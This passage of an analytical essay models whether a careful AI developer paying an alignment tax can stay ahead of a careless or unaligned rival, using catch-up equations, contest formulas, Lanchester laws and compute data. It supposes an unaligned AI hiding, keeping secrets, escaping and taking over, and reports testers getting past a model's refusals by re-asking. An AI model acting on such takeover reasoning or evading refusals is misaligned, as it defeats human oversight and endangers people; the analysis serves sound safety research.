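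Public research also helps a careful developer keep up. If nine-tenths of the developer's progress comes from public discoveries and the alignment tax slows only the remaining tenth, a 10% tax slows overall progress by 1%.

A constant time lag can still greatly reduce incomes. In the central scenario of *The staggering welfare consequences of catch-up growth*, an economic model from the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, slow adoption of AI leaves average incomes in the developing world at about a fifth of what they would be with no lag.

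### How much copying is enough

A simple equation, again only an illustration, shows how copying and an alignment tax interact. L is the leader's capability, which grows at a rate g, and F is the follower's:

dF/dt = (1 − τ)gF + δ(L − F)

The first term is the follower's own research, slowed by the tax τ. The second is copying, which closes a share δ of the remaining gap each month. If x is the follower's capability as a share of the leader's, then

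dx/dt = δ(1 − x) − τgx

The follower gains from copying and loses from the tax, and the two effects balance when

x = δ/(δ + τg)

If capability doubles every four months, the growth rate g is about 17% a month, and a 10% alignment tax makes the careful side grow about 1.7 percentage points a month more slowly than its rival. If the careful side closes 5% of the gap each month by copying, it ends up with 74% of its rival's capability, but only 37% if it closes 1%.

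In the running example, however, the careful side starts nine times as capable as its rival, so at first the rival copies from it. The table assumes that whichever side is behind copies at the given rate.

| Share of the gap copied each month | Rival overtakes after | Careful side then settles at | Careful side's final time lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.5 years | Nothing (its share falls towards zero) | Grows without limit |
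| 1% | 5.4 years | 37% of the rival's capability | 5.8 months |
| 5% | 2.5 years | 74% of the rival's capability | 1.7 months |

Copying removes most of the careful side's head start but later keeps it from falling far behind. Whether this helps the careful side overall depends on how it would use the extra years it would lead without copying, and on whether a rival that is slightly ahead can do serious harm.

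The result also depends on whether copying speeds up when research does. If research became ten times faster and the careful side still copied 5% of the gap each month, it would end up with 22% of its rival's capability instead of 74%. Its time lag would still halve, from 1.7 months to less than one. If copying also became ten times faster, the careful side would stay at 74%.

### Outgrowing the rest of the world

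Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), by Tom Davidson, asks whether the country that leads in AI could come to dominate through economic growth alone. When two economies grow at the same steady rate, their relative sizes don't change. But once AI and robots can do all kinds of work, a country can spend its output on more labour, which produces more output, and growth may keep accelerating. Davidson notes that most economists don't expect a large acceleration. His illustration uses the equation

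Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is an economy's starting output and k is a constant. This is the φ = 2 case of the growth equation, so output becomes infinite at time 1/(kY₀), and an economy twice as large gets there in half the time. The largest economy eventually produces almost everything.

Trade changes this because countries that trade extensively grow as one economy. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output. If it stopped trading while everyone else traded with one another, the others would start three times as large and would outgrow it. A country or trading bloc therefore needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest. With a 10% tax on its growth, it would need about 53%, so in this model the tax matters only if the two blocs are almost equal. The running example's careful side, with 90%, could easily outgrow its rival if its members traded with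 one another but not with the rival.

Davidson thinks the United States might produce more than half of world output after developing AGI. Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and he says a similar increase would bring the American share to about 70%. He presumably means an eightfold increase in American output relative to everyone else's, since the American share is already a quarter and can't itself rise eightfold. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half of world output.

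Breaking off trade would hurt the leader too, since no country makes everything it needs. If America were cut off from ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced chipmaking machines, it would have to rediscover how to build them. But if a sudden break cut every country's output to a third, a country that produced more than half of the world's output would keep the same share. It could use that position to negotiate terms that let it pull ahead, or it could reduce its trade gradually instead.

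The winning bloc might also split. If 51 of a hundred equal participants outgrow the other 49, 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25. Members who foresee this might refuse to form the bloc. Davidson thinks a shared ideology could keep a bloc together, and a single country would have a government to prevent a split.

The objection he finds most convincing is diffusion, the spread of technology from leaders to followers. Followers can copy discoveries that the leader had to make, as Japan and China did during their decades of rapid growth. OpenAI's announcement of o1, its first reasoning model, was enough by itself to make similar systems much easier to build. Customers who buy access to a model can train their own models on its answers, a technique called distillation. And a leader can hardly stop other countries from obtaining a single robot or chip to take apart.

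Trade makes this harder to prevent. Even if the United States had the best AI, most of the world's factories and workers would be elsewhere, so American companies would compete to sell their AI's services abroad. Davidson imagines superintelligent American systems showing German workers how to build robots with German machines. Those robots, and the next generation they built, would be in Germany. To stop this, the American government would have to forbid very profitable sales.

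He concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large and well-coordinated effort to stop diffusion. He thinks this would most likely happen if the United States and its allies extended their existing controls on chip exports to authoritarian countries. A small group that had seized power might also try to stop diffusion. In an appendix, he says it is less likely but still strikingly plausible that a single company could outgrow everyone else.

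Such an effort by the American government proved unpopular in July 2026, in a dispute described by the Japanese technology publication @IT in *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*. The Chinese company Moonshot AI had just released Kimi K3, which came close to the leading American models. Within a week, the White House stepped up its accusations that Chinese companies were illicitly distilling American models, and hinted at sanctions and a ban on American companies using Chinese models.

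Nvidia's chief executive published an open letter against restricting open models. Google and OpenAI, which compete with those models, signed it a day later, and 235 companies had signed by the end of the week. Many businesses had come to depend on open models. On OpenRouter, which offers models from many developers, Chinese models' share of business use rose from 4.5% in early 2025 to 63% in July 2026.

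### Research without human leakers

Kokotajlo replied to Davidson that technology diffuses at human speed. If the leading country invents things a hundred times faster than normal, engineers elsewhere still need months or years to take a new product apart and work out how to make it, by which time it is obsolete. Leaks may also stop, because when AI does all the research, no human employee knows the secrets, and a human spy can't get a job in a company staffed by copies of an AI. He expected it to be comparatively easy to stop AI systems from leaking, and hard for a less advanced country to hack a more advanced one.

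Davidson answered that engineers elsewhere would have AI too. Copiers start with clues that inventors lack, so he saw no reason why AI would speed up copying less than invention. He also suspected that technology spreads between countries much less through spies and hackers than through publication and sales, which would continue.

Kokotajlo expects g in the catch-up equation to rise without much change in δ, while Davidson expects the two to rise together. They traced their disagreement to whether followers would have comparable AI in time. Davidson guessed that with an acceleration as fast as the one in *AI 2027*, a scenario Kokotajlo co-wrote, a six-month lead could be equivalent to having a thousand times more researchers, who also thought four times faster and were much cleverer. He conceded that copying might then be too slow. But he expected followers to get nearly equal AI once software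 progress slowed, and to have time to catch up if the factories and robots took many years to build.

Kokotajlo seems right that a laboratory without human researchers would have one fewer source of leaks. This isn't enough to support his argument, because a leader who sells its best AI abroad gives followers a tool for copying everything else. His argument works best for a leader who sells only outdated systems and can do without the income it gives up. An unaligned AI in hiding would have even more reason to keep its best methods secret.

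Laboratories are far from leak-proof today. In *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2027*, an account of an interview, Kokotajlo says security experts at major AI companies have told him that the Chinese Communist Party has probably already penetrated their companies and could take anything it really wanted. The claim is second-hand and impossible to check.

### How far behind the followers are

The most useful measurements compare open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with the leading closed models, which their developers keep on their own computers. Open-weight developers have usually had less money and fewer chips, so how far their models lag reflects how well they make up for this through copying and their own research.

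In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open models lagged closed ones by an average of three months on its Capabilities Index. For January to May 2026, it found a lag of four months. For each day of that period, it took the best open model and looked for the latest date on which no closed model was clearly better. The lag is six months under a stricter rule that requires the open model's score to be higher outright.

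Both figures are probably too low. Epoch AI warns that open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers work harder at improving public scores. It also notes that closed developers don't always release their best models. *How far behind are open models?*, a comparison of public and private tests, concludes that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It adds that private tests may somewhat overstate the gap, because testers often run open models through outside hosting companies that can degrade their performance.

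The lag has not disappeared since May. Doubleword's *Prediction* (2026), a company blog post from June, extrapolated the trend on one benchmark to predict, half-jokingly, that open models would catch up on 3 December 2026. Across 18 benchmarks, though, it found that the average lag had hardly changed, at just under five months. When that day in December came, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the closed models and Amazon's Ergo 177 days. In some kinds of work there may be no lag. PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier* reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro beat OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a financial research test.

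Hacking matters more in a conflict, and open models are further behind at it. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, found a lag of four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for models released in the first nine months of 2025. On 70 short tasks, the best open model at the time, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI considers the simulated attacks weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has fewer of them. It also warns that future open models may not match the unusually large jumps that two closed models made in April.

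Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a similar figure for Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, using an Epoch AI index.

These lags give a rough idea of how fast followers copy. At a four-month doubling time, a follower four months behind has half the leader's capability. If it made no progress of its own, it would have to copy about 17% of the gap each month to stay four months behind. If its own research were 90% as fast as the leader's, it would have to copy only 1.7%. Open-weight developers presumably copy at a rate between these two, so the 1% and 5% in the table are not unreasonably high.

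Epoch AI's data also suggest that catching up takes much less compute than leading. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, scored within two points of GPT-5, released less than six months earlier, with an estimated eleventh of the training compute. If AI software becomes three times as efficient each year, ordinary progress over that period would explain a factor of only about 1.7. Copying could explain much of the rest, but so could more efficient designs, training aimed at the tests, or an error in the compute estimate for GPT-5, which Epoch AI labels speculative.

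It is unclear whether copying has sped up along with research. The overall lag grew from three months to four while the doubling time for task length fell from about seven months to four. On those figures, the leader's advantage, as a ratio, grew from about 1.3 to 2, as Kokotajlo would expect. In hacking, the lag shrank roughly in line with AISI's estimate of the doubling time, which fell from 8 months to 4.7, so the open models stayed about one doubling behind, as Davidson would expect. The ranges on these estimates are too wide to decide between the two views, and neither comparison involves research that AI does without people.

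### Capability without safeguards

Most of this evidence is about developers copying from companies that keep their models behind monitoring and filters, and that copying helps whoever skips those precautions. AISI points out that once a developer has published a model's weights, it can't monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model, and others can often undo the model's training to refuse harmful requests. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3 helped British and American government testers develop exploits and carry out attacks without refusing. The lag at least gives defenders some months to prepare.

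A careful side that copies from a careless leader gains less from copying, because it still has to make the copied system safe. If copying takes four months and alignment work takes one more month, the careful side is five months behind and has about 42% of the leader's capability instead of half. The catch-up equation leaves out this extra work and treats copied capability as ready to use.

The two sides may also leak secrets at different rates. Kokotajlo argues that one company can keep secrets from the rest of the economy much more easily than the rest of the economy can keep secrets from it, since a large coalition contains many people who might leak or sell them. In the running example, the careful side would be such a coalition, with nine-tenths of all resources. If the rival copied 5% of the gap each month and allowed no copying in return, it would take the lead after two and a half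 years, and its lead would then grow without limit. A commercial rival probably couldn't prevent all copying, because it has to sell its products, but an unaligned AI might.

The careful side can keep secrets too, though it would lose some sales and shared research. In the example, reducing the rival's copying from 5% of the gap each month to 1% would prolong the careful side's lead by almost three years.

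## How a gap in capability turns into winning or losing

In the catch-up example, a careful side that copies 5% of the gap each month ends up with 74% of its rival's capability. It might lose a few contracts or a war, depending on how much capability affects who wins, which the growth equations leave out. Tyre's drone battle raised the same problem.

Economists and military analysts have formulas for how a gap in capability turns into winning or losing, but nobody has fitted them to a contest between aligned and unaligned AI. The results for the running example are calculated from these formulas, not taken from any study.

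### How sharply strength decides

A *contest success function* converts the strengths of two sides into a chance of winning. The best-known version, from the economist Gordon Tullock, is

p = S^m / (S^m + T^m)

Here S is the careful side's strength, T is the rival's, and p is the careful side's chance of winning. The exponent m determines how much a difference in strength affects p. If m is 1, a side that is twice as strong wins two-thirds of the time. If m is 10, it wins 999 times in 1,000. Hirshleifer (1989) explains in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions* that p can also stand for a share of the prize. Read that way, the earlier assumption that influence is proportional to effectiveness is the case where m is 1.

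The table gives the careful side's chance of winning a single contest when a 10% tax lowers its strength by 10%.

| m | Equal resources, with tax | Nine times the resources, no tax | Nine times the resources, with tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 75% | 74% |
| 1 | 47% | 90% | 89% |
| 2 | 45% | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| 3 | 42% | 99.9% | 99.8% |
| 10 | 26% | almost 100% | almost 100% |

In a sharp contest (high m), the tax greatly reduces a careful side's chance of winning if it starts level with its rival, but doesn't matter if it starts far ahead. The rival benefits from a sharp contest only if it has already caught up.

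Suppose two sides have equal resources, but a 10% alignment tax leaves the careful side with a 47% chance of winning each engagement. If they fight 101 separate engagements and whoever wins most of them wins the war, the careful side has a 30% chance of winning the war. With 1,001 engagements, its chance falls to 5%. A small, constant tax can therefore become decisive without any feedback into growth, provided that the sides are nearly equal and luck in one engagement doesn't carry over to the next.

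The careful side is less likely to win once the gap has had time to grow. At 74% of its rival's strength, it wins 43% of the time if m is 1, but only 5% of the time if m is 10.

Tullock's formula depends only on the ratio of the two strengths. Hirshleifer compares it with a formula that depends on the difference between them:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(k(T − S)))

The constant k has the same role as m. With k at 0.04, a value Hirshleifer uses in his examples, a careful side with 90 units of strength has a 40% chance against a rival with 100. If both sides grow tenfold, to 900 and 1,000, its chance falls to 2%. A constant 10% handicap could therefore become decisive just because both sides grew. This assumes that k stays fixed as the forces grow, which is doubtful. Growth would also help a careful side just as much if it were ahead.

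Hirshleifer expects the ratio formula to suit idealised battles, with full information and nowhere to hide. The difference formula suits conflicts with refuges, poor information and victors who tire or lose interest, where even a side that doesn't fight keeps something. An unaligned AI hiding among the world's computers seems closer to the second kind of conflict. Sung-Ha Hwang, an economist who estimated both kinds of formula using battles from seventeenth-century Europe and the Second World War, reports no consensus among economists about which is more plausible.

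In both formulas, strength means what a side commits to the contest, which may be much less than it owns. In one of Hirshleifer's examples, winning is worth four times as much to one player as to the other. The first player commits 66 units and the second commits nothing, so the first has a 93% chance of winning. If a careful side with nine times the resources committed only a tenth of them, as Christiano supposes, it would win 45% of the time at m = 1 after the tax.

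### Evidence from board games

The best measurements of m for AI systems come from board games. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 models to play Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. The models learned by playing against themselves, using a method called AlphaZero. The boards were three to nine cells wide, and Jones rated the models by playing 2,800 saved versions of them against one another.

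He reports that an agent with twice its opponent's training compute wins roughly two-thirds of the time. His fitted curve implies a slightly higher rate. It rises 500 rating points for each tenfold increase in compute, so doubling the compute adds about 150 points, which the rating formula converts into a 70% chance of winning (m = 1.25). Both estimates imply that an agent with 10% less compute than its opponent wins about 47% of the time.

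Jones noticed that the two-thirds figure matches the result of a simple game, which he credits to Paul Christiano. Each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of compute, and the highest number wins. A player with twice as many draws as its opponent wins two-thirds of the time. In the same way, a strong player might be one that has searched through more strategies, and a weaker player would sometimes find the best one by luck. Jones treats the similarity as a coincidence until someone finds it in other games.

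Extra compute helped less in the next games tested. Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, trained AlphaZero agents on Connect Four and on Pentago, a five-in-a-row game with a rotating board. They found the same kind of formula, but m was only 0.55 in both games, so an agent with twice the compute should score about 59%, counting draws as half. From Jones's data they calculated an m of about 1.3 for Hex. They don't know why the figures differ, though Jones also varied the depth of his networks and they did not. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) still cites both results. It adds that in Hex extra compute helped equally on every size of board, so it was no more decisive in harder versions of the game.

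With nine times the compute, a careful side would score about 94% in Hex and 77% in Connect Four, and the tax would lower each score by about one percentage point. In the earlier example, a developer whose cycles are 10% longer has half its rival's capability after 44 months. If capability worked like compute in Hex, the slower developer's chance of winning would have fallen from 50% to about 30% by then.

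Jones also found that an agent can make up for less training by thinking longer. A tenfold increase in training compute replaced about a fifteenfold increase in compute during play. At that ratio, an agent trained with 10% less compute would need about 13% more compute per move to play as well. A careful developer could therefore offset some kinds of alignment tax by running its systems with more compute, if it has spare chips.

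These games are fairer than real conflicts. Both players know the rules, can see the whole board and begin in nearly equal positions. Skill at small board games also has a limit. In Connect Four, the largest networks came within ten rating points of perfect play, after which making them larger gained almost nothing. Nobody knows whether competitors in war or politics could reach a similar limit.

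### Numbers against quality

Frederick Lanchester and M. Osipov independently worked out equations for armies wearing each other down during the First World War. In the version called the *square law*, every soldier can aim at any enemy, so each side loses soldiers at a rate that depends on how many enemies are shooting:

dX/dt = −bY and dY/dt = −aX

X and Y are the numbers of soldiers on the two sides. The coefficients a and b measure quality, which is how many enemies one soldier puts out of action in a given time. Doubling an army doubles its fire and spreads the enemy's fire over twice as many targets. An army's strength is therefore its quality multiplied by the square of its numbers.

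Under the *linear law*, a force's strength is its quality multiplied by its numbers. The law covers hand-to-hand fighting, in which each soldier can face only one enemy at a time, and unaimed fire into an area, where a larger force offers more targets.

Suppose both sides have 1,000 units and the tax makes the careful side's units 10% less effective. If they fight to the end, the careful side loses everything under both of Lanchester's laws. The rival has 316 units left under the square law and 100 under the linear law. To tie, the careful side would need 5.4% more units under the square law and 11% more under the linear law. Lanchester's laws don't include chance, and Hirshleifer treats them as the limit of Tullock's formula when m is infinite.

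With 9,000 units against 1,000 under the square law, the careful side wins and loses 62 units, compared with 56 without the tax. To overcome being outnumbered, the rival would have to make its units about 73 times as good as they were at the start (9² × 0.9), or 8.1 times as good under the linear law. If the tax instead made the careful side's units improve more slowly, and quality doubled every four months, the rival would need about 21 years to gain a large enough quality advantage under the square law and ten and a half under the linear law.

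The careful side might be nine separate groups that don't fight together. Under the square law, a rival that attacked them one at a time would destroy the first, be left with 316 units and lose to the second. The careful side would survive poor coordination in this case, but only because the rival has to fight each group and can't repair its losses in between.

The square law assumes that each unit can destroy only one other unit at a time and that losses build up gradually. It doesn't apply to nuclear weapons, or to any other weapon that lets one unit kill thousands.

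The laws also fit historical battles poorly. Pincombe, Pincombe and Pearce (2010), in *Putting the art before the force*, note that in more than ninety years of use nobody had validated them for complex land battles. *Attrition Models of the Ardennes Campaign* (1998) found that neither law fitted the daily records of that campaign. Lucas and Turkes (2004), in *Fitting Lanchester Equations to the Battles of Kursk and Ardennes*, concluded that none of the basic laws fitted either battle particularly well or consistently fitted better than the others. According to Pincombe and colleagues, the laws explained about a tenth of the variation in daily losses at Kursk in that study.

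An earlier study did better by dividing Kursk into phases, such as attacks on prepared defences and withdrawals. The laws then explained about 80% of the variation, but so did using the average losses for each phase, without the laws. What the armies were doing seems to have mattered more than how many soldiers they had.

Pincombe and colleagues found that the ratio of the two sides' losses at Kursk moved in the opposite direction from the square law's prediction. From the fourth day on, the amount of small-arms ammunition the Germans used was unrelated to how many of their soldiers were fighting. If more soldiers don't mean more shooting, the square law's reason for favouring numbers no longer holds. The careful side therefore can't assume that 5.4% more units will be enough, and the rival can't assume that it needs units 73 times as good. These studies tested daily losses, not who wins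 wars, so they don't show that a ninefold advantage is worthless.

### Contests the defender must win every time

If a rival can attack repeatedly and needs to succeed only once, the careful side has to win every round. With nine times the resources and m = 1, its chance of winning is 90% in one round and 35% (0.9¹⁰) in all ten of ten rounds. The tax reduces these figures to 89% and 31%. Having to win ten times in a row therefore lowers the careful side's chance by 55 percentage points, and the tax lowers it by another four.

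At m = 1, the careful side would need about 94 times the rival's resources to have a 90% chance of surviving all ten rounds, or 105 times with the tax. Raising m, which makes the contest depend more on strength and less on luck, is far more effective than adding resources. If m were 2, nine times the rival's resources would give the careful side an 88% chance, or 86% with the tax.

The calculation also assumes that a failed attack doesn't weaken the rival. Suppose instead that each failure halves its strength, because defenders find and shut down some of its servers or arrest the people helping it. The careful side's chance of surviving ten rounds then rises from 35% to 81%, or from 31% to 79% with the tax. If the first failure exposed the rival completely, the careful side would need to survive only one round. This supports Christiano's suggestion that a majority should act to stop a dangerous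 minority as well as outgrow it.

The rounds may not be independent. If a defence either works against every version of an attack or fails against all of them, ten attempts are no more dangerous than one, and the careful side's chance is still 90%. For real defences, the chance is probably somewhere between that and the 35% for independent rounds.

Sometimes an attacker has to succeed at every step. A rival trying to take over might have to steal computing power, avoid detection and then defeat an army. With a 10% chance at each of these three steps, it would succeed once in 1,000 attempts. The careful side's alignment tax would raise that to 1.3 in 1,000. Destroying something may take only one step, so a nine-to-one advantage at each step protects the careful side far better against conquest than against destruction.

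### When both sides invest more

The *offence-defence balance* is how much an attacker must invest to overcome a given investment in defence. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) model invasions and software attacks and find that, in both models, extra investment by both sides first helps the attacker and later helps the defender.

Their software model is about "zero days", flaws that an attacker knows about and the defender does not. Suppose a system has N flaws, the attacker finds A of them at random and the defender finds and fixes D. The attacker can expect to be left with

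A × (N − D) / N

usable flaws. With 100 flaws and equal effort, if each side finds 50, the attacker has about 25 that the defender missed. If each side finds all 100, the attacker has none.

In this model, a 10% tax can nearly double the attacker's opportunities. If the attacker finds 10 flaws and a defender with nine times the resources finds 90, the attacker has one usable flaw on average. The tax reduces the defender's finds to 81, which leaves the attacker with 1.9 usable flaws, because the share of flaws the defender misses rises from 10% to 19%. But if both sides then increased their effort by a little under a quarter, even the taxed defender would find every flaw, and the tax would stop mattering.

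That good outcome depends on programmers not adding new flaws faster than defenders remove old ones. The model also assumes that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated. Garfinkel and Dafoe point out that automated tools may find the same flaws for everyone, which would help the defender, since an attacker gains nothing from a flaw that is already fixed. They consider the short-term effect of automation ambiguous.

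In Garfinkel and Dafoe's invasion model, a defender has to guard a whole border while the attacker chooses where to concentrate. Suppose the border has ten crossing points, each with room for one unit of force, and each defending unit can stop two attacking units. With two units on each side, the defender has only 0.2 at each point. The attacker sends a full unit to each of two points, and 0.6 gets through at each, or 1.2 in total. With five units on each side, the defender has 0.5 at every point and nothing gets through. Their historical example is the Maginot Line. France did not extend these fortifications along its border with Belgium, partly because of the cost, and Germany went around them in 1940.

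For defence to win eventually, it is enough that four conditions hold:

- Full protection at any one point defeats an attack there.
- The defender can afford to protect every point fully.
- At lower spending, the attacker can find gaps.
- The attack as a whole succeeds only if it succeeds somewhere.

Missile defence probably fails the second condition. Even with unlimited interceptors, a ship could hardly surround itself with them, because they would get in one another's way. If the defender has two interceptors for every missile and each interceptor hits 70% of the time, 9% of the missiles get through. Nine missiles get through in an attack of 100 and 90 in an attack of 1,000, so a larger exchange favours the attacker. Garfinkel and Dafoe think that swarms of defensive drones might achieve full coverage, because drones can hover, coordinate and fight several attackers in turn, but they are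 far from certain.

AI could let an army operate more drones or a team find more flaws, which moves both sides along the curve the models describe. It could also create forms of attack with a different curve, which the models don't describe.

### Cyber, biological and conventional conflict

In *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, Tabarrok (2023) describes a familiar exchange in which one person warns that AI will help anyone make a bioweapon and another replies that AI will make the vaccine. He expects neither offense nor defense to gain a large advantage. Deaths in war as a share of population have varied by several orders of magnitude but show no long-run trend, despite enormous changes in technology.

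*Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"* objects that deaths in conflict don't measure the offense-defense balance, though its author finds the lack of a trend interesting. This is a good objection. Defending a city against nuclear missiles is much harder than destroying it, yet these weapons have killed nobody in war since 1945, largely because the countries that own them fear retaliation. An unaligned AI that expected its developers to delete it might have much less to fear from retaliation. A steady average also offers limited reassurance if a single loss would be permanent.

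Conventional war gives a careful majority its best chance. Preparations are hard to hide, attackers lose weapons and troops when an attack fails, and defenders can often retreat and fight again. By a long-standing rule of thumb, an attacker needs three times the defender's forces at the point of attack. Surprise can provide that local advantage, as it did for the Allies in Normandy, but a rival with a tenth of all resources would struggle to do this across the whole world. The main doubts are about missiles, and about drones if defenders can't achieve full coverage.

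Cyberattacks are much closer to the ten-round contest. An attacker can try thousands of targets, may lose very little when an attempt fails, and may need only one overlooked flaw to get in. People who expect defence to win reply that defenders can search their own code before releasing it and fix the flaws they find before anyone can exploit them. Attackers also often need more than one flaw. Stuxnet, the American and Israeli attack on an Iranian nuclear plant, used four zero days.

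Most victims of hacking recover, so losing one round in ten may be tolerable unless the attacker steals a copy of a dangerous AI system or disables the computers that everyone else's defence depends on. Defenders also have to install the fixes they find, and the legal and political limits that Byrnes describes may prevent them from protecting systems they don't control.

In biological conflict, one successful attack could be enough. Garfinkel and Dafoe left pathogens to future work, and applying their conditions gives a mixed answer. Protecting everyone in advance looks impossible if each pathogen needs its own vaccine, because the attacker can choose a pathogen that nobody has prepared for. People who expect defence to win put more hope in clean indoor air and good protective equipment, which work against many pathogens. An attacker also has to complete several difficult steps before it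 can release anything.

Contagion makes gaps more dangerous, since each infected person can infect others, but it also means defenders don't have to protect everybody. In the standard formula for epidemics, an infection that each patient would otherwise pass to three people stops spreading once two-thirds of the population are immune. If a vaccine protects only 90% of those who receive it, 74% of people need it instead of 67%. Measles, which one patient can pass to about fifteen people, has a threshold of 93%, so giving everyone a vaccine that protects 90% of recipients would not stop it.

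## Whether defenders hold more compute, better data and earlier access

The running example gives the careful side nine times its rival's resources. That ratio is about right if the resource is AI chips, the rival is China and the careful side is everybody else. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself.

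But careful and careless developers can be in the same country. If the rival is a single company, or an AI system running on that company's chips, the careful side's advantage may be much smaller. Chips also help defence only if somebody uses them for it.

### How AI compute is divided

China's share is hard to estimate because many of its chips may be smuggled. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 equivalents were smuggled through 2025, measured against Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total. If the estimate for the other two-thirds is right, the total could be between about 1.6 million and 2.9 million. Chinese factories probably won't close the gap soon. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and says the share could fall to around 1% by 2028 if Huawei can't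 get foreign memory.

The best figures for companies come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), which estimates how much compute, owned or rented, five leading developers used in December 2025. The last column compares each estimate with a world total of 16 million.

| Developer | Compute used (million H100 equivalents) | 90% range | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|---|
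| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | 4% |

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) gives a rough estimate of the world total. Chip makers had sold about 20 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2025. If installation takes three months, 16 million were operating by then, and the five developers used about 38% of the world's AI compute. If it takes six months, only 12 million were operating, and the five used about half.

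None of these companies has close to nine times the compute of another. OpenAI had 2.8 times as much as SpaceXAI. The careful side would have nine times as much as a rival the size of SpaceXAI only if the other four companies pooled all their compute. If the rival were the size of OpenAI, the other four together would have just 2.5 times as much.

The largest developers' share of the world's compute is also growing. OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold in 2025, while the world's roughly tripled. In an illustration from Epoch AI, two companies that together start with 20% of the world's compute and keep growing at those relative rates would have 40% after two and a half years and about 80% within five. A careful side that included both companies would be very strong. If one of them became careless or lost control of its systems, the careful side's rival could start with a large part of the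 world's compute.

### Compute that isn't defending anything

Most of this compute goes to work other than defence. OpenAI split its 2025 compute roughly evenly between research and serving customers. About half of Google's goes to its cloud business, including business customers' use of Gemini models, and the rest goes to DeepMind and uses such as recommending videos. Outside estimates suggest that Meta split its compute about evenly between advanced AI and recommendations in mid-2025. These companies presumably use a small share of their compute for defence, though nobody has published a total.

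Suppose a rival has a tenth of the world's compute and uses all of it to attack, while the careful side has the other nine tenths. The careful side has to devote 11% of its compute to defence to match the rival, or a little over 12% with the alignment tax. If it devotes only 5%, the rival has more than twice as much compute for attack as the careful side has for defence.

An AI company could move more chips to defence in an emergency. A data centre that answers customers' questions in the morning could be searching code for flaws in the afternoon. Some of those customers are already defenders. But a company that switched its chips to defence would lose sales and might break contracts, so it would need to be fairly sure there was an emergency.

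Ownership of AI compute is more concentrated than its use. By Epoch AI's count, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs, and Anthropic agreed to rent a whole data centre from its competitor xAI, now SpaceXAI. Concentrated ownership could help defenders, because an escaped AI system that needed more chips would probably have to get them from one of a few large firms, which could disconnect it if they noticed that their customer was an escaped AI.

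### Reaching a dangerous capability first

The case for the defenders also depends on timing. Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown argued in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) that the largest investors in compute will tend to discover new capabilities first. As chips and training methods improve, training a model of a given quality gets cheaper, so more people can do it (the access effect). The same improvements also let the largest investors train better models than before (the performance effect). Dangerous capabilities do spread, but the companies that discover them first have some time to prepare everybody else.

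A simple calculation gives a rough idea of how long a compute lead lasts. If training efficiency triples every year and budgets stay the same, a developer with a ninth of the leader's compute can train an equally good model two years later. A 10% tax on the leader's compute shortens that lead by 35 days. If both budgets also triple each year, the lead is one year and the tax shortens it by about two and a half weeks. AISI measured even shorter lags of four to seven months for open models at hacking, probably because followers copy leaders as well as spending on compute.

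Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, argues in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) that trying to keep a dangerous capability from spreading will eventually fail. She therefore argues that governments and companies should use the time before it spreads, which she calls an "adaptation buffer", to prepare. If the capability is finding software flaws, preparing mostly means fixing them.

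For this to work, the first developer has to recognise what its model can do, keep control of it, and get either the model or its findings to the people who need them. In 2026 the leading companies tried to do the last of these. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected defenders instead of releasing it to the public, and OpenAI set up its Daybreak programme to give defenders access to its models for security work. Restricting access may also slow copying by making distillation harder. But it doesn't slow a rival's own research, and a defender outside the chosen group benefits only if someone inside it fixes software they both use.

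### Finding flaws is faster than repairing them

A flaw that a defender finds may stay open for months, because somebody has to confirm it, tell the software's maintainers, write a repair that doesn't break anything else and persuade users to install it. AI can enormously speed up finding flaws without speeding up these later steps much. Publishing a repair also shows attackers where the flaw was, so users who are slow to install it may be in more danger than before.

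In an invented example, defenders with early access to a model find 1,000 flaws and repair 100 a month. The table shows how many are still unrepaired when attackers get a model that can find them too.

| Length of the buffer | Flaws still open | With repairs 10% slower |
|---|---|---|
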